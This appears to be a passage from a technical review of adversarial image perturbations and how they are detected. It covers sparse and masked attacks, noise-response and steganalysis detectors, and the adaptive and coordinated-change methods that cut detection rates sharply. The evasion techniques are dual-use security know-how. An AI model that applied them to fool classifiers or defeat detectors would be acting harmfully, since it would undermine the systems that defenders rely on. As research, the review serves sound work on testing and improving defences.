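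Modas and colleagues also kept each pixel value within a small interval around its original value. Limits above about 25 grey levels hardly affected sparsity, but tighter limits required changing more pixels. In photographs of animals, the changes were often around the head, though in many cases they also appeared elsewhere. Sparse attacks can therefore concentrate changes on the object without using any measure of visual similarity.

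Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, found sparser perturbations than SparseFool did. They tried eight extreme colours at every pixel, ranked the results and tested combinations of the most effective changes. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, their attack succeeded 93% of the time and changed a median of 50 pixels out of 50,176. SparseFool always succeeded but changed a median of 101 pixels.

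Extreme colours are easy to see, so Croce and Hein also tried a limit based on local variation. For each colour channel it is

$$|x'_k - x_k| \le \kappa\, x_k \sqrt{\min(s_k^{\text{hor}},\, s_k^{\text{ver}})},$$

where $s_k^{\text{hor}}$ and $s_k^{\text{ver}}$ are the standard deviations of the pixel and its two immediate neighbours in each direction, and $\kappa$ sets the overall strength. In a perfectly flat area the limit is zero, and it is also zero along a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge. This perceptual constraint does produce exact zeros, because it forbids changes instead of making them expensive.

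Overall, though, the limit made the perturbations much less sparse, because it takes more changes to alter the label when each one has to be faint. In Croce and Hein's example photograph, the unrestricted attack visibly changed 0.04% of the pixels. With the limit, the changes were invisible but covered 2.7% of the pixels, nearly 70 times as many. On colour thumbnails, the unrestricted attack left only 2.2% of the pictures correctly classified when it could change up to 10 pixels, while the restricted version left 52.4% even when it could change up to 100. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that perceptual constraints generally make perturbations sparser.

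Recent attacks need very few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) starts with a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. The attack uses the gradient to choose which pixels to swap and what colours to use, but keeps a swap only if the margin falls. This check is necessary because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and turning a pixel from one extreme to another is a large one. On ImageNet, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was between −0.21 and 0.04. When the attack accepted every swap, the share of photographs still classified correctly was 9 to 24 percentage points higher.

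After this attack changed 20 pixels in each photograph, an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 17.2% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 3.3% with 50 changed pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, and to 0.9% with 100. An adversarially trained transformer still classified 26.4% correctly with 50 changed pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead penalises a smoothed version of L0, and the penalty can apply to single colour values, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

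Changing few pixels doesn't make an attack hard to detect. In nearly every setting with 10 to 100 changed pixels, the statistical test in *USAD* (2026) always detected the attack (a power of 1.000).

### Masks

A mask leaves every pixel outside a chosen region unchanged, so when that region is an object, the changes fall on the object by design. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) takes its mask from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. The attack has access only to the classifier's output scores. It tries changing blocks of pixels inside the mask by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, keeps the block that helps most, and then refines that block in smaller and smaller pieces.

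The table gives results on Inception v3 with up to 10,000 queries per picture.

| Attack | Success | Pixels changed | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious Attack, which changes every pixel | 98.5% | 100% | 22.2 |
| The same attack inside the mask | 96.0% | 35.5% | 13.5 |
| TVDBA, which has an SSIM term | 96.9% | 19.8% | 10.8 |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 3.4% | 3.6 |

TVDBA, which includes an SSIM term, changed nearly six times as many pixels as the Saliency Attack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SSIM term, because the two attacks also search differently and Dai and colleagues did not run TVDBA without it.

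Dai and colleagues tested their attack with and without its mask on a separate set of 1,000 photographs. The attack changed 3.8% of the pixels with the mask and 4.2% without it, so most of the sparsity comes from the gradual refinement. The perturbations were also nearly the same, which suggests that the search tends to find the object even without the mask because the classifier is most sensitive there. When they allowed changes only outside the object, the attack still changed the label 78.2% of the time, but it needed 6.5% of the pixels.

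In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues instead shift pixels slightly inside a mask over the most prominent region, and enlarge the mask as the search goes on. Their images had an average SSIM of 0.9987, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for three attacks that alter the whole image. They don't report results without the mask, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from it. Shifting also leaves some pixels inside the mask unchanged, because moving a pixel within a patch of uniform colour has no effect.

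Masks can also guide a search without confining it. Mi, Tang and colleagues, in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, want to stop people from using someone's photographs to train an image generator to imitate their face. The perturbation here disrupts a generator instead of a classifier. The owner marks the face with a mask $m$, and the method maximises

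$$\|\Delta \odot m\|_2^2 - \|\Delta \odot (1-m)\|_2^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the generator's error when it tries to remove noise from the picture. This raises the error on the face and lowers it elsewhere, but the perturbation itself may fall anywhere. A further term penalises low-frequency changes, much as Luo and colleagues do.

Mi and colleagues call their perturbations selective and don't count the changed pixels, but their figures imply a minimum. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.3, which is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 4.4 grey levels. If no value moved by more than the stated limit of 8, at least 30% of the values must have changed. The perturbation therefore isn't sparse in the way a 50-pixel attack is, though it may be fainter than earlier ones.

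They also tested a version that confines all changes to the mask. The FID score improved from 27.0 to 18.6, but protection became weaker, so changes outside the face evidently help to protect it. A score for the quality of the imitated faces rose from 0.03 to 0.07 with one training method and from 0.21 to 0.31 with another, compared with 0.24 and 0.38 without any protection.

### Rounding and thresholds

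Ordinary image files store whole grey levels from 0 to 255, so saving an image removes any change smaller than half a level. If the changes of 0.9 and 0.2 in the first example were grey levels, rounding would turn them into 1 and 0 without any L1 penalty. If the perturbation were half as strong, both would round to 0. The rounded image has to pass the test again, because rounding can restore the original label.

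Rounding to whole grey levels can undo the changes to most of a picture. In the ImageNet experiment by Chen and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed values by an average of 0.22 grey levels. At most 44% of the values can therefore have changed by half a level or more, so rounding would reset at least 56% of them. The perturbation would then look fairly sparse, even though the attack has no sparsity or perceptual term.

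How sparse a perturbation is also depends on whether one counts pixels or colour values. Croce and Hein count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. By that count, an attack that changes a random half of the colour values changes about seven in eight pixels.

Difference maps have a similar problem when they show only changes above some threshold. If the changes in a picture are spread evenly between 0 and 4 grey levels, a map that shows those above 1 marks 75% of the pixels. Halving the perturbation reduces this to 50%, and halving it again leaves the map blank, though the pattern of changes is the same each time. Setting the threshold relative to the largest change avoids this, but then a single very large change can raise the threshold above all the others.

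A perceptual term often makes the perturbation smaller, as the low-frequency penalty did for Luo and colleagues, and the smaller size alone can make it look sparser.

### Measures for a fair comparison

Three measures together describe a perturbation well. The first is L0 after rounding, as a share of all pixels. The second is the share of the total squared change that falls in the 1% of pixels that changed most. The third measures concentration on the object, and is the share of the squared change inside the object's outline divided by the share of the picture that the object covers. A result of 1 means that the object received the share of the change that its area would predict.

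For example, the object covers 20% of a 10,000-pixel photograph. One perturbation changes 100 of the object's pixels by 10 grey levels and the remaining 9,900 pixels in the photograph by 1. The table compares this perturbation with a weaker copy and with one that changes every pixel equally. The last two columns are calculated from unrounded values.

| Perturbation | L0 after rounding | Squared change in the top 1% of pixels | Object's share divided by its area |
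|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels in 100 pixels, 1 level elsewhere | 100% | 50% | 3.0 |
| The same pattern at a third of the strength | 1% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 1 level everywhere | 100% | 1% | 1.0 |

By L0 alone, the second perturbation would look a hundred times as sparse as the first, though they have the same pattern. The first and third would look equally sparse, though only the first is semi-sparse. The last measure has a ceiling that depends on the object's size, since a perturbation of an image whose object fills half the frame can't score above 2, so attacks are best compared on the same photographs. The SSIM-based overlap with Grad-CAM++ that Pochimireddy and colleagues report would be about 1.9 on a similar scale.

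### The comparison that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of a perceptual term, a researcher would run the same optimiser on the same pictures with and without the term. The perturbations from both runs should have the same L2 length, because a weaker perturbation loses more of its changes to rounding. Both runs should also have the same success rate, because an attack that fails on difficult pictures includes only the easy ones in its average, and those may need fewer changes.

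At a tight L2 budget, the version without the perceptual term will usually succeed more often, because only the budget restricts it. Researchers can match the two versions on both budget and success rate by choosing a budget at which both almost always succeed, or by comparing only the images on which both succeed.

Elliott and colleagues ran their own objective without the perceptual loss, but they didn't match the L2 lengths. Mathematically, a smooth perceptual term would probably have little direct effect on L0 at matched L2 lengths, except by pushing some changes below half a grey level. It could still greatly change the share of the perturbation in the top 1% of pixels or its concentration, and the direction would depend on the measure and the photograph.

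## Detection from the classifier's response to noise

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) claimed in *Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that their perturbations are better placed than ordinary ones and "undetectable by state-of the-art-methods". They tested one detector, and in the introduction they claimed more modestly that the perturbations bypass "an existing approach".

That detector comes from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019). It adds random noise to the picture and measures how the classifier's scores change, rather than looking for suspicious patterns in the pixels.

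### How the noise test works

If the classifier labels a picture $y$, its log-odds for another class $z$ are

$$\ell_{yz}(x) = C_z(x) - C_y(x),$$

which is negative because $y$ has the highest score. The test adds noise $\eta$ many times and averages the shift:

$$s_{yz}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell_{yz}(x+\eta) - \ell_{yz}(x)\big].$$

It then subtracts the mean shift $\mu_{yz}$ for clean pictures with label $y$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_{yz}$. It flags the picture if, for any class $z$,

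$$\frac{s_{yz}(x) - \mu_{yz}}{\sigma_{yz}} \ge \tau_{yz},$$

where $\tau_{yz}$ is a threshold for that pair of classes.

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a bird as "plane", with scores of 6 for "plane" and 5 for "bird". The log-odds of "bird" against "plane" are −1. Over many noisy copies, the scores average 5.6 and 5.4, so the log-odds rise to −0.2, a shift of 0.8. If the same noise shifts clean photographs of planes by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the attacked picture's shift is 4 standard deviations above that average. A threshold of 3 standard deviations would flag the picture, even though its label is still "plane".

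Each pair of classes needs its own standard because classifiers confuse some classes more easily than others. If noise normally moved the log-odds between cats and dogs by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a shift of 0.8 would be unremarkable.

Roth and colleagues used several kinds and strengths of noise, with 256 noisy copies for each, and took a majority vote. In their main tests, they set the thresholds so that the detector flagged less than 1% of clean pictures. The detector caught 99.1% of pictures altered by projected gradient descent on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour pictures used in most of these experiments. It caught at least 99.6% on five ImageNet networks.

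The direction of the shift also helps predict the original label. On a seven-layer network, a version of the method that predicts this label classified 89.5% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 3.9% for the undefended network.

### Why noise exposes ordinary attacks

Roth and colleagues moved away from an adversarial image along the perturbation and at right angles to it, and found that the sideways steps raised the probability of the true class. The region in which the attack works is therefore narrow, and they call it an adversarial cone. Random noise moves the image almost entirely sideways, because in an image with 3,072 values a random direction is typically within about a degree of a right angle to any given perturbation.

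This kind of noise doesn't usually restore the original label. The true class gains probability faster than any other class, but on average it never becomes the most likely one, so the test measures shifts in the scores rather than label changes.

The network's last features help to explain the cone. A class score is a weighted sum of these features, $C_y(x) = w_y^\top\phi(x)$, so any change $\Delta\phi$ shifts the log-odds by

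$$(w_z - w_y)^\top \Delta\phi.$$

Roth and colleagues found that attacks moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size, and that the movement lined up unusually well with the difference between the two classes' weights. Adding noise to an adversarial picture then moved the features partway back. Adversarial pictures were slightly further from a decision boundary than clean ones, at an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary does not explain their response to noise.

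A feature penalty, like the one in the perceptual-ball objective, might make this test less effective by limiting how far the attack shifts the log-odds. If noise reverses a tenth of the shift, the log-odds move back by 2 after an attack that shifted them by 20, but by only 0.5 after one that shifted them by 5.

However strong the penalty, the attack must move the log-odds by at least the original margin to change the label. With a margin of 3 and a weight difference of length 2, the features must move by at least 1.5. The penalty can remove feature changes that don't help to change the label, but the noise test doesn't measure those directly. To affect the test's result, the penalty would have to stop the attack from overshooting or make the new label more stable under noise.

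### The test on the perceptual perturbation

Elliott and colleagues ran the detector's published code on CIFAR-10 with its default seven-layer network. They penalised changes at the fifth, tenth and fifteenth operations, and say they did not tune this choice. To match the detector's original tests, they limited each pixel change to 8 grey levels and the search to 20 iterations. The Carlini and Wagner attack in the comparison had no pixel limit, though its changes usually stayed below 8 grey levels.

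All four attacks reduced the network's accuracy to about 4%. The table gives their detection rates, with false positive rates in brackets, next to those Roth and colleagues had reported for the same type of network.

| Attack | Roth and colleagues | Elliott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 95.0% (0.8%) | 74.5% (2.3%) |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies | 75.5% (2.8%) | 32.8% (2.2%) |
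| Carlini and Wagner | 91.6% (4.8%) | 56.6% (2.4%) |
| Perceptual perturbation | not tested | 14.5% (2.4%) |

The perceptual perturbation was clearly the best at evading the detector, even though the attack made no use of the detector in its search. The noise-averaged attack did use it, by following gradients averaged over noisy copies of the picture, a method Roth and colleagues designed to test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. The detector still caught more than twice as many pictures from the noise-averaged attack as from the perceptual one.

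But the perturbations are detectable. With a 14.5% detection rate, the detector was six times as likely to flag a perceptually perturbed picture as a clean one. If the results for separate pictures are independent, it would have a 79% chance of flagging at least one of ten perturbed pictures, compared with 22% for ten clean ones.

### Noise settings

The detector performed much worse for Elliott and colleagues than it had for its designers. They describe the difference for projected gradient descent as slight, but the detector missed about 25% of attacks in their tests, compared with 5% in the designers' tests. After a brief investigation, they suggest that the method is sensitive to the choice of noise and that the package's default settings may differ from those in the original paper.

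Roth and colleagues allowed twice as many false positives for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so a looser threshold may explain part of the gap there. It can't explain the gap for projected gradient descent, where they had more detections and fewer false positives.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, give direct evidence that the strength of the noise affects detection. They tested the detector on a different CIFAR-10 network, using an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss and a limit of 8 grey levels. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 38% of the altered pictures when the noise had a standard deviation of about 1.3 grey levels, and 97% when the noise was ten times as strong.

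The perceptual-ball experiment used the same detector settings for all four attacks, but these settings weakened the detector more against some attacks than others. Compared with the original results, its detection rate was 20 percentage points lower for projected gradient descent and 43 points lower for the noise-averaged version. With better settings, the rate for the perceptual perturbation might have been anywhere from slightly to much higher.

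### The missing control

The larger problem is that Elliott and colleagues didn't run their own attack without the perceptual term. Their attack differs from projected gradient descent in its optimiser, loss and L2 penalty as well as in the perceptual term. It also differs from Carlini and Wagner's attack in several ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the perceptual term.

The loss could matter a lot here. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the detector's score combines the classifier's confidence in its label with the fragility of that label under noise. If the label's lead over another class is its score minus that class's score, the shift in log-odds is the lead before the noise minus the average lead after it.

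Three invented adversarial pictures show how this works. Assume again that clean pictures shift by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Adversarial picture | Lead before noise | Lead after noise | Shift | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 12 | 10 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Just across the boundary | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Moderately confident and stable | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

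Projected gradient descent tends to produce the first kind of picture because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it tends to produce the second kind. The perceptual-ball objective pulls the margin towards a fixed target and penalises overshooting it, which could bring a picture closer to the third kind even without a feature penalty.

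The size of the perturbation is another possible cause. Roth and colleagues note that weaker attacks are harder to detect. The perceptual-ball objective penalises L2 length, while projected gradient descent limits changes to 8 grey levels but doesn't penalise their size within that limit. Size can't be the full explanation, though, since the detector caught more than half of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises L2 length.

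Elliott and colleagues also redrew the cone plots. The cone appeared for projected gradient descent and its noise-averaged version, but not for the perceptual perturbation or Carlini and Wagner's attack. They suggest that this may be related to the L2 norm, which both of the latter attacks use. If so, the perceptual term does not explain the missing cone. A missing cone also does not guarantee a low detection rate, since the rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack was 57%.

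An easy control would be to set the weight on the feature penalty to zero and keep the same optimiser, margin target and pixel limit. A detection rate near 15% would mean the penalty had contributed almost nothing, while a rate near 57% would make it the likely cause of most of the difference. The two runs would also need similar margins and L2 lengths.

Elliott and colleagues ran their method without the perceptual loss in the 2021 version of the paper, but only in tests of explanations. Neither that version nor its *Supplementary Material* (2021) contains the detection experiment or the claim that the perturbations are undetectable.

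### Evading the detector without a perceptual term

Later work shows that attacks can evade this detector without a perceptual constraint. Hosseini and colleagues reduced its detection rate to at most 2.2% on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues, using the detector's own code, reduced it to 0%. Both teams kept to the usual limit of 8 grey levels. Broadly, they looked for pictures that would be mislabelled and whose scores would also behave like those of clean pictures.

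According to Tramèr and colleagues, the detector rests on the false assumption that all adversarial images share the peculiarities of standard attacks. They also demonstrated weaknesses in twelve other published defences, most of which had already been tested to some extent against attackers who knew how the defences worked. They leave open whether the noise test would hold up better on an adversarially trained network, whose scores are harder to manipulate.

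The same argument counts against calling any perturbation undetectable, because a low detection rate describes one attack against one detector, and the defender can change the detector. Hosseini and colleagues trained a small neural network on the classifier's scores for clean and noisy copies of each picture. With the weakest noise, this network caught 98% of ordinary attacks, compared with 38% for the original test, so the scores contained information that the original test had not used.

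Their new attack evaded this network as well. They then trained another detector on pictures from the new attack, and it caught 63% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. After they adapted the attack again, its detection rate fell to 1.7%. Elliott and colleagues did not train a detector on perceptual perturbations, so their experiment can't rule out that a detector trained on a few thousand of them would catch most of the others.

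### How researchers test current detectors

Recent papers still use the idea behind the noise test. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to medical scans, adding a few percent of Gaussian noise and checking whether the prediction moves back towards its original value. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) covers parts of the image instead and measures how unstable the label becomes. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) makes small changes to the input and compares the shift in the prediction with the shift in the network's intermediate features. An attack with a feature penalty would be an especially interesting test of this last method, because such an attack is designed to change the prediction while keeping intermediate features close to the original.

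*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that uses a much richer set of responses, taken from models like CLIP that score how well a picture matches a piece of text. The detector compares each picture with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. From the scores it calculates 43 numbers, including measures of how the matches are spread across subjects, whether related phrases get similar scores, and how much the scores change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A small neural network then uses these numbers to decide whether the picture is adversarial.

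They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial picture gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 50%. When they trained and tested the detector on the same kind of attack, AUC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95% across three datasets and three models. In one setting with an AUC of 98.7%, the detector caught 92.9% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Of the measures added to the basic scores, stability under small changes helped most, raising detection at that false positive rate from 74% to 88% on its own.

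Against attacks that also took the detector into account, average AUC fell sharply, to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, a dataset of larger images. The detector still did better than four simpler ones under the same conditions.

One of their comparisons supports the suspicion that an attack's loss affects detection. On CIFAR-10, a detector that uses only the model's confidence had an AUC of 90% for projected gradient descent and 70% for Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same model. The difference disappeared on Tiny-ImageNet, where both AUCs were above 99%, so the effect also depends on the data.

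Some indirect evidence also suggests that the location of the changes matters for detection. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector that uses CLIP's sensitivity to added noise. The detector did worse on Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which both look for a small perturbation, than on attacks such as projected gradient descent. The changes from the first two tended to follow edges in the picture, while those from the others looked more like random noise.

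An SSIM constraint or a low-frequency penalty also shifts changes toward edges and texture, so either might make this kind of detection harder. But Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool have no perceptual term, and both make unusually small changes, so the lower detection rate could be due to the size of the changes rather than their location.

*AEGIS* (2026) similarly reports that attacks are harder to detect when they preserve much of a picture's structure while changing its meaning or spatial layout. Its AUC was 96.1% for a simple one-step gradient attack and 94.2% for projected gradient descent. The average over five categories of attack was 91.8%, which implies an average of about 89.6% for the other three. This gap is modest, and far smaller than a fall to 14%.

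Some recent work makes detection rates easier to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold to give a 2% false positive rate on clean pictures, then tests the detector on other datasets and on attacks it has not seen. *VoteAlign* (2026) counts only the pictures that an attack has changed from a correct label to a wrong one, because failed attacks could otherwise distort the detection rate.

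The choice of attacks is less helpful. *FeatureLens* (2025), which uses image features, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) are further examples in the table.

| Detector | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|
| *VoteAlign* | Five gradient-based tests, all with an L∞ limit of 3 grey levels |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Projected gradient descent, a version with momentum, Carlini and Wagner, the AutoAttack suite, smooth warping |
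| *FeatureLens* | One-step and projected gradient attacks, Carlini and Wagner, a ready-made set of adversarial pictures |
| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | Sixteen attacks, including patches, rotation, blur and AdvAD |

None of these attacks constrains SSIM or LPIPS, or penalizes feature changes. *Provable Adversarial Detection* describes its set as including "perceptual" perturbations. AdvAD scores well on perceptual measures, but it has no perceptual term.

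Smooth warping is perhaps the closest substitute for perceptual-ball perturbations in these tests, because it moves parts of the picture slightly instead of adding noise. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of at least 99.2% for warped pictures when they trained it on warping, and between 90.1% and 96.6% when they trained it only on projected gradient descent. A detector can lose some accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of change and recover it with training on that change. These tests don't show whether the same would happen with perceptual-ball perturbations.

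## Detection from pixel statistics

Detectors can also use only the picture's pixel values, without the classifier. Many of these methods come from steganalysis, which uses statistics to detect weak hidden changes in images, usually those made by steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures by slightly changing some pixels. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) applies such methods to adversarial perturbations, following a remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples are "a sort of accidental steganography".

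### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

A pixel's neighbours usually predict its value well. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, adapt one of the earliest methods in steganalysis, which predicts each pixel from the eight around it:

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{sum of the four side neighbours}) - \tfrac{1}{4}(\text{sum of the four corner neighbours}).$$

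The test averages the prediction errors over the picture, with weights proportional to $1/(5+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the surrounding pixels. An error in a smooth area therefore counts more than the same error in a busy one.

A program can easily detect some changes that are too faint to see. Suppose the prediction errors in a patch of clear sky have a variance of 1, and an attack randomly raises or lowers each pixel by one grey level. Changing a pixel adds 1 to the variance of the errors, and changing its neighbours adds 1.25, so the variance rises to 3.25. Over 10,000 pixels, chance would usually move the measured variance by only a few percent. In foliage where the errors have a variance of 400, the same attack raises it to 402.25, and the program probably wouldn't detect the difference.

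The program would also miss a change that is equal across neighbouring pixels, because the weights in the prediction add up to 1. Raising a pixel and all its neighbours by 10 grey levels also raises the prediction by 10, so the error stays the same.

Schöttle and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits altered by projected gradient descent. They set the threshold high enough to avoid any false positives on 50,000 training pictures, and found none in their tests either. For an ordinary network, the detection rate was zero when pixels could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, 52.9% at 0.10 and 98.2% at 0.15. For an adversarially trained network, it was 4.7% at 0.30 and 84.8% at 0.40. They report that the perturbations against the adversarially trained network changed neighbouring pixels more evenly, which kept the pixels closer to their predicted values.

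These changes are visible, since 0.10 is about 25 grey levels, and a digit on a plain black background is much easier to check than a photograph. But the adversarially trained network resisted the weak attacks and the detector caught the strong ones, so their combined accuracy never fell below 96%.

### Pricing each change by how detectable it is

People who hide messages use the same statistics to decide where to hide them. They give each possible change at each pixel a cost that reflects how detectable it would be, and these costs form a cost map. One method, MiPod, uses

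$$w(\ell) = \frac{\ell^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the change in grey levels. Here $\sigma^2$ is the local variance of the residual, which is what remains after a filter has removed the predictable part of the picture. A change of 2 levels costs 4 where $\sigma$ is 1, but only 0.01 where $\sigma$ is 20.

The formula comes from comparing two hypotheses about a pixel: that it is unchanged, and that it has been changed by $\ell$. Under the first, its residual follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Under the second, the mean is $\ell$. At a residual of zero, the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability density to the second is $\ell^2/(2\sigma^2)$. MiPod's cost is twice this, but the factor of two doesn't affect which pixels have the lowest cost.

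The local SSIM penalty, the squared change divided by $2\sigma^2 + C_2$, is almost the same as the cost map's, so both lead to the gradient-times-variance rule. The cost map lacks the constant $C_2$, so it favors textured areas more strongly. It penalizes the same change 100 times as much in an area with variance 25 as in one with variance 2500, compared with 47 times under SSIM.

The two variances also measure different things. SSIM uses the variance of the pixel values themselves, even where they are easy to predict. On a wall that brightens steadily from left to right by 3 grey levels per pixel, the variance in an evenly weighted window of 11 by 11 pixels is 90, so SSIM penalises a change there about a quarter as much as on a wall of uniform brightness. The residual variance could still be close to zero, because each pixel is the average of its neighbours. Changes on this wall would have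 high values on the map and be easy for a detector to find, even though SSIM penalises them less.

### A test with modern detectors

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, tested both attack and detection on ImageNet photographs. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, a compact classifier, and trained three detectors on 15,651 pairs of original and altered pictures, using a simple one-step gradient attack to make all the altered ones. Two of the detectors, SRM and SCRMQ1, apply a linear classifier to thousands of statistics about neighbouring pixels. SRM uses only brightness, while SCRMQ1 also uses colour. The third, SRNet, is a deep network designed for steganalysis. Its early layers avoid averaging, which would blur fine detail.

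The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%. L2 lengths are in grey levels, and DDN is an attack that produces whole grey levels directly.

| Attack | L2 | SRM | SCRMQ1 | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

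SRNet detected attacks it had never seen as well as the one in its training set. Projected gradient descent made perturbations less than a third as long as the one-step attack's, but SRNet's detection rate was only 0.2 percentage points lower. The perturbations were not hard to detect even though they were also fairly sparse. If values change only by whole grey levels, a perturbation with an L2 length of 84 can alter at most 7,056 of the picture's 150,528 values, or 4.7%.

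Sparse changes can also reveal that an image contains a hidden message. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025) discuss earlier work in which a few changes, or even one, were enough for trained networks to detect such messages in some JPEG images.

The 2018 paper on steganalysis reported accurate detection even of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce that performance with SRM. They suggest that their attacks were subtler or that rounding the pictures to whole grey levels made a difference. If one picture in a thousand were adversarial, even SRNet would raise more than 50 false alarms for each attack it caught.

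### How much placement helps

To make attacks harder to detect, Bonnet and colleagues kept projected gradient descent as the attack and varied how they converted its fractional changes into whole grey levels. The baseline kept the L2 length small. The alternatives instead kept the total cost low, as measured by a cost map, while preserving the wrong label. HILL, a simpler cost map than MiPod, assigns low values where the picture has a lot of fine detail. GINA starts from MiPod's values and favours changes that go in the same direction as others nearby or in the other colour channels.

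Each method had a narrow version that considered two whole-number values per pixel, and most also had a wide version that considered four. The attack succeeded on about 88% of the images in every case, so differences in success rate can't explain the results.

| Conversion to whole grey levels | L2 | SCRMQ1 | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| HILL, narrow | 93 | 74.8% | 86.1% |
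| HILL, wide | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| MiPod, narrow | 100 | 74.9% | 84.0% |
| MiPod, wide | 114 | 72% | 82.6% |
| GINA, narrow | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% |
| GINA, wide | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

Moving the changes into texture lowered SRNet's detection rate by 7 to 11 percentage points. Adding coordination lowered it by 49 points in the narrow version and 73 in the wide one, although the perturbations became two to nearly three times as long as the baseline. SCRMQ1 flagged about as many of these pictures as it did clean ones, so it was no better than guessing. The chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. (The paper attributes the second figure to the narrow version, but it matches the wide one.)

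The prediction test explains why coordination could matter so much, since neighbouring pixels that change together still look normal compared with each other. The same is true of colour channels. Fine detail in a photograph usually appears in red, green and blue at once, so changing only one channel breaks that pattern, even in dense foliage. MiPod's cost doesn't reflect this because it adds up the pixels separately, regardless of whether their changes go in the same direction.

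Placement in texture therefore accounts for a small part of the drop, about a seventh judging by the wide versions of MiPod and GINA. Placement mattered more for a version of EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples, where MiPod lowered SRNet's rate from 87.5% to 67.5% and GINA lowered it to 14.2%. GINA also chooses the changes in stages, so coordination may not explain all of the remaining difference.

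These results suggest that an SSIM constraint would do little by itself to hide a perturbation from a detector like SRNet, because the constraint places changes in much the same way as MiPod. This evidence is indirect, because the cost map affected only the final conversion, which kept each pixel within two grey levels of the value the attack had produced. A constraint applied throughout the search could move the changes much further, and could also favour uniform shifts in brightness, which SSIM penalises little in bright areas.

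### Retraining the detector

The one-step attack was the only attack in SRNet's training data. Coordinated changes may leave traces of their own, which a detector could learn from examples. Bonnet and colleagues left training a detector on such examples to future work, so their low detection rates apply only to detectors that were not trained on the new method.

Their later paper, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, concludes that steganographic methods are effective against forensic detectors. It more cautiously calls the perturbations "less statistically detectable", whereas the 2020 paper says that steganography helps to make them "statistically undetectable". Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, deal mainly with the rounding problem and show that an attack can survive conversion to whole grey levels or JPEG without extra distortion.

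Research on hidden messages gives some idea of how retraining a detector might affect its results. In *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples* (2018), adversarial changes helped pictures with hidden messages pass as clean, but only when the detector had not trained on pictures altered this way. After retraining, it caught them easily. The paper then limits how strongly the changes push the detector towards "clean", and reports that this works better than ordinary steganography.

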